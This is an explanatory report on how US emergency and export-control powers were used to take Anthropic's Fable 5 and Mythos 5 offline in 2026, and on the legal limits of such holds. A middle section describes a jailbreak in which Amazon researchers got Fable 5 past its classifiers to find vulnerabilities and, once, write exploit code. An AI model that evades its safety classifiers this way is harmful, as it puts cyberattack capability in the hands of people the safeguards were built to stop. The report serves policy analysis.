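# Using emergency powers to delay the release of advanced AI models: law, precedent and reuse by later governments

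## What emergency powers are and how a government can hold back an AI model

An emergency power is a legal power that lets the executive branch of a government respond to a threat by acting faster, or going further, than ordinary law allows. Governments have mostly used such powers in wars, epidemics and financial crises. In June 2026 the United States Commerce Department used one to issue an order under export-control law, and two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline for 18 days. Both were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable of their time. People who want governments to hold back such models fear that someone will use them for cyberattacks or to build weapons, or that the developer will lose control of them.

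A developer can release a finished AI model in an afternoon, but ordinary law takes much longer to make. A federal agency that wants a new rule normally publishes a proposal, collects public comments and then issues a final text, which tends to take many months. A bill in Congress can take longer, or fail. Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the liberty and national security program at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gave the general case for emergency powers in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025). She said that Congress gives the president unusual discretion until the crisis passes or Congress has had time to legislate for it.

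In the United States, emergency powers come mainly from Congress rather than the Constitution (Goitein, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) also lists powers that the Constitution states or implies, and powers that presidents have assumed they hold. Statutes matter most for AI models, because a company that disputes an order will first ask which act of Congress authorises it.

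### Three routes to a hold

A hold is any delay, condition or withdrawal of a model's release that a government causes, by order or by request. A government can get one in three ways.

A president who formally declares a national emergency can use powers granted by certain statutes. The most important of these for technology is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict transactions with some foreign link.

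An agency can instead use a standing authority, a national-security power it can use quickly and without an emergency declaration. Export controls, the leading example, require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. The Commerce Department can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without public rulemaking. The government issued the June 2026 order this way.

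Officials can also ask the developer to delay the release, implying that an order may follow if it refuses. The developer may agree because it can then negotiate the length and terms of the delay and avoid a public order against its product. But doubts about the government's legal authority weaken such a request. If the developer's lawyers conclude that no statute covers the model, the company can refuse and release it.

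Some of these routes leave less of a record than others. The president has to publish a declaration of emergency. A letter to one company may stay private unless someone discloses it. A request may be just a phone call, and a court may then find no order to review.

### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

Emergency declarations follow a procedure that Congress set in the *National Emergencies Act* (1976). A few years earlier, a Senate committee had begun to study what would happen if the country ended the only emergency known to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found that four were in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a report on how Congress can end an emergency. The 1976 act cancelled the powers based on those four declarations, effective two years later, and set rules for new ones.

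The president declares the emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress at once and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. No vote in Congress comes first. Congress also left the word "emergency" undefined, so the act itself contains no test that a threat has to meet. (Disasters and public health emergencies have separate statutes with their own declarations.)

Declaring an emergency does not itself give the president any powers. Under section 301, he must next specify the provisions under which he or other officials will act, and he cannot use any emergency statute until he does. He can specify them in the declaration or in later executive orders, so he can add new powers to an emergency that is already running.

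The Brennan Center lists 150 statutory emergency powers, of which 137 can become available when the president declares an emergency and 13 only when Congress does. Lower figures still circulate, partly because the Brennan Center (2019) counted 136. The total is a poor guide to what a government could do about AI, because the powers cover many fields and each has its own conditions. Goitein's examples in the Michigan Public interview range from transport and communications to agriculture and military deployment. The provision that President Trump invoked in 2019 to help build a wall on the Mexican border concerns military construction and would not help an official take a model offline.

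Emergency orders can be very specific. Trump declared an emergency over the security of the power grid on 27 August 2026, according to *Спецрежимный президент*, a survey of American emergency rule in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. His order banned the purchase and installation of foreign-made electrical equipment, including software, that an attacker could exploit to sabotage the grid or shut it down.

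During the emergency, the president and the agencies keep a file of the orders and rules they issue under it. The president also reports to Congress what the emergency cost in each six-month period.

An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president renews it. To renew, he publishes a notice in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress within the 90 days before that date. Congress does not have to approve, and the act sets no limit on the number of renewals.

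The president can end an emergency by proclamation at any time. Congress can end it by joint resolution, with set deadlines for each step. The committee that receives the resolution has 15 calendar days to report it, and the full chamber then has three days to vote. The same deadlines then apply in the other chamber. If both chambers pass the same text, passage takes at most 36 days under these deadlines. If they pass different texts, a joint committee has six days to settle the differences, and the chambers have another six to vote on the result.

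Either chamber can vote to set aside the act's deadlines, and the Congressional Research Service found nothing in the act that enforces them. It also found that Congress does not routinely carry out the review that the act calls for every six months during an emergency. Both chambers appear to treat the review as a chance to vote if a member introduces a resolution, rather than as a duty.

The bigger obstacle is the president's veto. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the original act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of mechanism in 1983, and Congress then replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a simple majority in Congress can normally end an emergency only if the president who declared it, or his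 successor, agrees.

Between 1976 and February 2025, members of Congress submitted 16 resolutions to end national emergencies. One became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency on which Trump had based tariffs against Canada (Fortune, 2026), and the resolution, *H.J. Res. 72* (2026), went to the Senate Finance Committee on 12 February.

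When an emergency ends, the government loses the powers that came with it, but completed actions stand, pending proceedings continue, and penalties already incurred remain due. A developer that broke an emergency order in March could still owe the fine after Congress ended the emergency in June.

### Senator Sanders's declaration of 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, declared on the Senate floor that AI was a national emergency. The speech had no legal effect, and no vote followed it. Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can make a formal declaration under the National Emergencies Act, so the speech did not unlock any of the 137 emergency powers.

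The subheading of The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* said Sanders was calling on Donald Trump to act, but Sanders is quoted asking for "bold action from Congress". He did say "Mr. President" during the speech, but senators address whoever is presiding over the chamber that way.

Sanders wanted Congress to pass legislation that "pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human abilities. He and Representative Greg Casar had already written such a bill, which had been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. He planned to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

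If a president had used the same words in a formal proclamation, the government would have gained less power than they suggest. The president would still have had to name a statute that covered the model. Congress can impose a pause without an emergency by passing an ordinary law, subject to the president's veto and the Constitution.

### Forms of release

How much a hold can achieve depends on who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers put models to use in three main ways.

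The AI models most people know are hosted, meaning that the weights stay on servers run by the provider or by a cloud company on its behalf. Users send requests to these servers over the internet and receive answers. Because every request passes through the servers, the provider can close the service, restrict it to certain customers or countries, or block certain kinds of request, and it can reverse any of these decisions later. A government that wants to hold back a hosted model needs to deal with only a few companies, each of which can comply quickly. However, users keep whatever the model gave them while it was available, whether that is a business report or working attack code.

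A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download. Amazon's Ergo, which Jeff Bezos unveiled on 1 December 2026, is one example. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Bezos describing it as a model with 1.1 trillion parameters (another word for weights) that customers can modify and run on their own hardware or on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service. The same model can therefore be both hosted and published. If the government ordered Amazon to withdraw Ergo, Amazon could remove it from Bedrock the same day, but copies already downloaded would still work.

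Before either of these, and sometimes instead of them, a developer uses the model inside its own company, where outsiders may not know it exists. Internal use matters because developers now use their models in research to build the next ones. According to Phillips, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the same week that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research. The company chose to do this itself, so it does not count as a hold, but a government could seek the same condition.

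To stop a company from using a model internally, the government would need a power that covers internal use. A rule that applies when a company sells or exports a model does not obviously do so. Export controls can cover some internal use, because many AI researchers are foreign nationals. If a company gives a foreign employee access to controlled technology, even at an American office, the rules count this as an export to the employee's home country (a "deemed export"). Even with such a power, the government would have to learn about the model, and somebody would have to check that staff had stopped using it.

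| Form of release | Delay it beforehand? | Attach conditions? | Reverse it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes | Yes, and the provider can tighten or relax them later | Mostly: access ends, but users keep past outputs |
| Published weights | Yes, if the government acts before publication | Weakly: licence terms restrain only people who obey them | No |
| Use inside the developer's company | Yes, if the government knows of the model | Yes, but outsiders find compliance hard to check | Partly: use can stop, but the research it produced remains |

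### Why nobody can recall published weights

Weights are a file, so anyone who has them can make a copy and keep the original. At one byte per parameter, Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters take up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. Once a few thousand people in several countries have the file, a recall would require finding each of them and getting them to delete every copy, with no way to confirm that they had. A US order does not bind most of those abroad, and the developer cannot shut the model down remotely, because a downloaded model runs without contacting its maker. For the same reason, the developer cannot repair a fault discovered later in copies people already have. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

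Limiting who first receives a model's weights helps only while every recipient keeps them private. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating.

After a model is published, a government can still order the developer and the large download sites to take the file down, and forbid domestic cloud companies to run the model. Hardware also limits who can use a large model. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its parameters for each token (the small piece of text that a model handles at a time), but the machine has to hold all 1.1 trillion in memory. Running it at a reasonable speed therefore takes a server with many high-end chips. These obstacles would deter casual users, but they would do much less to stop the users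 officials worry about most, such as a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group, which can get both the file and the chips.

To fully hold back a model whose weights will be published, a government has to act before the upload. Officials therefore need to know about the model in advance and have a legal power, or a credible threat, ready by then. If the model is hosted instead, they can still act after its release.

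## Export controls: the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one model but have different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it gave this less restricted version only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers, blocked it from helping with tasks that looked like hacking. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

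A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class. Anthropic said at the launch that people would probably find jailbreaks of Fable 5, since no developer seemed able to rule them out.

### From Amazon's finding to a worldwide shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem.

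*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models, largely because of the threat of cyberattacks on the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Jassy added that the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models worried him, but the order that followed named only Anthropic's.

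On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke by phone with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Politico, as cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). President Trump approved the decision, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

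Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the time given in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m., less than two days after Jassy's conversation with Bessent.

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NewsTimes ran its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction and warned of criminal and civil penalties. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic could apply for licences through a government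 website, and the requirement would last until the Commerce Department changed or withdrew it in another letter.

The export regulations broadly define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a customer in Paris, a Canadian student in Boston and an Indian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices.

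The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, because email addresses and payment cards do not show it. Any foreign user it missed could have put the company in breach, so Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* noted.

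The order led to a worldwide shutdown partly because Anthropic's account system did not verify users' citizenship. A provider that had already verified it could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving Americans. In that case, if the government wanted to keep dangerous cyber capabilities from everyone who might misuse them, including criminals in the United States, an export order would have only partly achieved its aim.

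The shutdown also cut off people working on security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

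### What the government and Anthropic each said

The fullest public account of the government's side is a post on X on 13 June by David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He described it as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand.

Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and Amodei refused. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and would lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned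 Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government.

Anthropic described the same jailbreak as narrow. In its 12 June statement, the company said the government had offered only verbal evidence of the technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier.

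On 30 June, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited the single flaw. If these results are right, removing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of anything in Amazon's report. But the results concern only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and officials may have worried about what a more determined attacker could do with the same technique. Anthropic's answer, that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, again rests on its own assessment.

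The two sides' accounts of 12 June are closer than Sacks's word "refused" suggests. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that officials demanded a fix or a withdrawal, and that the company responded by arguing that other models could do the same things. Anthropic's statement that evening did not mention the demand. The company had a new classifier ready 18 days later, so it probably could not have fixed the fault within a 90-minute deadline. It could have withdrawn the model, but chose not to until the letter arrived.

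One outside expert who read the Amazon report, Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, said it did not involve mass exploitation of the model and that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Her view supports Anthropic's, but Anthropic gave her the report. No outsider has verified what Amodei told officials on the phone or what the government's own experts concluded about the risk. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic has reported this agreement, which would be awkward for the department.

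The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked.

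Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak with the company. If Semafor's report is true, a new classifier would have addressed only part of the government's concern.

Critics suspected a more political motive, because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Neither fact proves retaliation, but the second is hard to reconcile with Jassy's warning that the problem extended to every developer.

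### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The talks had ended without agreement by the next day, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had held other models to the same standard, and who in the administration could decide to restore access. Lutnick's letter had included no conditions for lifting the restriction, and the members also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get it lifted.

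On 26 June, the date by which the members had requested a reply, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use the model, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, as Reddie noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The Commerce Department said it had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach someone the government wanted to exclude, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. On the same day, OpenAI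 released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners.

The department lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Sources count the days differently because the licence requirement lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, while Fable 5's users waited 19 days to get it back. Some news reports rounded the period up, including *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which gave it as "about three weeks". The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 received government approval after 14 days.

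By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also announced four commitments, some of which extended work it was already doing:

- It will give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
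- It will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the government dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic did not say whether breaking those commitments would bring the requirement back. Officials' early access to models could matter more than the classifier in later efforts to delay releases, because officials who test a model before release can object while the developer still controls every copy.

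Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a way to score jailbreaks. Its proposal has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. A government could use such a scale to decide when a jailbreak justifies a hold. In June the industry had no agreed scale, and Lutnick's letter contained no standard.

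### The law behind the letter

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Wilfully breaking these rules is a crime, according to a Justice Department court filing, and an individual can get up to 20 years in prison.

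The Act is a standing authority, so nobody had to declare an emergency to issue the June order. After the previous export-control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the regulations in force under IEEPA for 17 years by renewing a national emergency every year. The 2018 Act made that unnecessary, so none of the checks in the National Emergencies Act, such as the yearly renewal, applied to the June order.

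The 2018 Act also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which normally requires public comment on new rules and lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. A developer therefore cannot easily win in court by showing that officials misjudged a jailbreak. It generally has to show that they exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution.

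Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company. In August 2022 the government used one to stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, weeks before a public rule covered the whole industry. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters usually concerned particular buyers, whereas the Anthropic order covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security called unprecedented.

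Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service or serve its purposes. It applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also covered users in Canada and Britain. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

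The government could reply that the rule also covers diversion, and that someone in an allied country could pass a model's answers to a Chinese agency. But someone could also pass on the output of almost any useful software, so this reading would let the department use a rule about certain countries to restrict an item everywhere.

The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, which suggests that Congress expected the department sometimes to act before it had written a full rule. But the section also sets out a process for identifying those technologies that includes consultation between agencies and public notice. The four House members asked whether the department had followed this process before it treated the two models as controlled technology and, if not, what entitled the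 department to skip it.

### Weights, outputs and use

An export licence requirement applies only to exports, and with a hosted model it is hard to say what is being exported. Rozenshtein considered whether it could be the weights, dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model.

The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. Sending them to a data centre in another country would be an export. Giving a foreign employee in San Francisco direct access to them would probably be a deemed export. But a user of a hosted model never receives the weights, so a control on the weights alone would hardly have affected Anthropic's customers. It would have applied mainly to the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that they included some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

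The Biden administration added model weights to the list of controlled technologies in January 2025, through its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. As a result, in June 2026 the Commerce Department had no listing for model weights that it could apply to Fable 5. If the rule had survived, developers would have known in advance which models it covered, but it would still have been unclear whether a control on weights applied to people who only used the models through a website.

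A control on dangerous outputs would be closer to the government's concern. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user the information needed to build such software, that answer might itself be an export. This approach avoids the difficulty that the user never sees the model's internals, because the developer clearly releases the answer to the user.

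Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not say which outputs or controlled items concerned him. A rule covering only certain outputs would normally lead to better filters rather than a shutdown, because most of what people ask an AI model has nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work well enough, and the two sides disagreed about that.

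The letter could bar ordinary foreign users from Fable 5 only if their use of it counted as an export. The shutdown depended on this reading, which is the most doubtful of the three. For a user abroad, the government would have to show that Anthropic sent the model out of the country, even though the weights stayed on the provider's servers. For a foreign user inside the United States, it would have to show that Anthropic released the technology to that person, even though users see only the model's answers and not its weights, source code or design.

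BIS's past statements weaken the government's position here. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay draws a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreign person in the United States the source code of a controlled program can be a deemed export, but the regulations exclude object code from this rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

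The essay expects the government to rely on the risk of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The government could argue that foreign access lets a rival take the technology gradually, without seeing the weights. This is a serious policy concern, but it supports restrictions on people who send suspicious volumes of requests far better than a ban on every foreign user. And if sharing object code is not a controlled release merely because the code can be reverse-engineered, it is difficult to see why a chatbot's answers should be one because they can be used for distillation.

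Defenders of the government's case argue that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of capability they exist to govern, as Loveless (2026) sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. That is a good reason for the department to have power over the model, but it does not show that letting someone use a model amounts to transferring it. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that it covered all foreign access. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

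In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein took the vote as a sign that the House thought new legislation was necessary to cover remote use. A judge might give this limited weight, since legislators sometimes pass bills to clarify a power that an agency already has, and the House is only one chamber of Congress. Still, the bill makes it harder for the government to claim that the power was obvious all along. Even if the bill became law, it would apply only to technology on the control list, and model weights were no longer on that list after the AI Diffusion Rule ended.

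### Models that anyone can download

Export controls are weaker still against published weights. The regulations do not apply to most software and technology that is available to the public without restriction. Once a developer has posted a model's weights for anyone to download, BIS can no longer require a licence to send a copy abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule also exempted published weights.

The harder case is a developer that has announced a release but has not yet uploaded the weights. Because the weights are still private, an "is informed" letter could in theory require the developer to get a licence before making them available to foreigners. The developer would answer that publishing the weights without restriction takes them outside the regulations, and that the government was using an export rule to stop publication at home. No court has decided how these arguments would apply to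 model weights.

The department could try to change the rule, because the exclusion for published material is in its own regulations. Those regulations already control some published encryption software. A new exception for powerful AI models would give the department a clearer basis for acting before a model is uploaded, but it would raise free speech questions.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have used the same exclusion for Fable 5, since so many people had access to it. This defence seems weak. The public could use Fable 5, but Anthropic never published the weights. If the company argued that its users never receive the model, it could hardly also argue that it had given the model to the public.

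### The lawsuit over the order

Anthropic disagreed with the order but did not challenge it in court, though a customer did. Anthropic had reasons to negotiate rather than sue. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, it was losing sales each week the models were offline, and it would have been suing the officials who could lift the restriction.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, which probably strengthened its case. The government could have argued that Anthropic, not the order, cut off Legion's American staff, but the order plainly covered the Canadians. Legion told the court that it had instantly lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development", as quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer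 sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and that it could never recover the lost ground in such a fast-moving industry.

Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and to issue a preliminary injunction blocking its enforcement while the case continued. The Administrative Procedure Act claim had to overcome the exemption for export-control decisions. The Export Control Reform Act claim looked more promising, because Legion could argue that using a hosted model is not an export. Legion also invoked IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, presumably in case the government turned to that law.

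The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane, 2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion, quotes one of the firm's lawyers saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that, or on whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export. The Commerce Department could therefore send the same kind of letter to another developer, whose lawyers would have no precedent on whether it was lawful.

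## A declared national emergency and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

If a court had ruled in June 2026 that foreigners who use a hosted model do not receive an export, the Trump administration could have tried to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline under IEEPA. Besides exports, the act covers the use of property, and transactions involving it, whenever a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in that property, so the government would not have had to prove that anything left the country. But the president must declare an emergency about a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the act gives him no power over information that crosses the border.

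Presidents rely on IEEPA more than on any other emergency statute. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, it was the sole or main basis for 65 of the first 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act. Most of these emergencies led to sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals. The oldest, which President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, is still in force.

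### What the president has to show

The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and concern national security, foreign policy or the economy. IEEPA does not define "unusual and extraordinary", and presidents have interpreted it broadly. In 2025 Trump applied it to trade deficits, which the United States had run every year since the 1970s. When importers sued, the government argued that no court could review his declaration, and the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on that argument. A president who cited an AI model able to find and exploit software flaws would probably satisfy a judge that the threat met the standard.

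The threat must also have its source "in whole or substantial part" outside the United States, which is harder to show for a model built in San Francisco. The president would have to point to foreigners who might misuse the model, such as hackers working for another government or a rival laboratory copying it through distillation. That argument is plausible for cyberattacks, because many of the most capable attackers work abroad. But if officials mainly feared that the developer would lose control of the model, the threat would originate in the United States and IEEPA would be the wrong law to use.

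A president might not need to declare a new emergency. In April 2015 President Obama declared one over malicious cyber activity from abroad. President Biden relied on that emergency in his 2023 executive order on AI, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a model useful for cyberattacks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the 2015 emergency remained in effect and could support new measures.

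The president's orders must "deal with" the declared threat. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down Trump's drug-trafficking tariffs on this ground, because taxing lawful imports did not deal directly with smuggling. Higher courts decided the case on other grounds, so it is unclear whether this reading will last. If it does, and an order cited Chinese hackers but cut off users in Canada, the government would need to explain how cutting off those users dealt with the hacking threat.

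The president can act only on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Courts have read this phrase broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to unfreeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois. The charity legally owned the money, but the court held that foreigners had an interest in it because they stood to benefit from it.

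A president who meets these conditions gets wide powers. IEEPA lists nine verbs, including "regulate", "prevent" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealing, including use, transfer and exportation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan multiplied the two lists to get 99 permitted actions. The verb "block" suits a hold especially well because the president may block a transaction while an investigation is pending, so officials could cut off access to a model first and test it afterwards. Another clause of the same section, *Presidential authorities*, lets him prohibit bank payments in which a foreigner has an interest. He could use it to stop foreign subscribers from paying for a model without restricting the model itself.

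### The Berman Amendment

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, a limit that matters a great deal for AI. Congress passed this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment after Representative Howard Berman, in 1988 so that trade embargoes would not keep out foreign books and films.

The 1988 text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, listed publications, films, photographs, tapes and similar materials. In 1994 Congress widened it to cover "any information", commercial or not, "regardless of format or medium of transmission", according to the official code on GovInfo. Congress also added compact discs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds to the examples.

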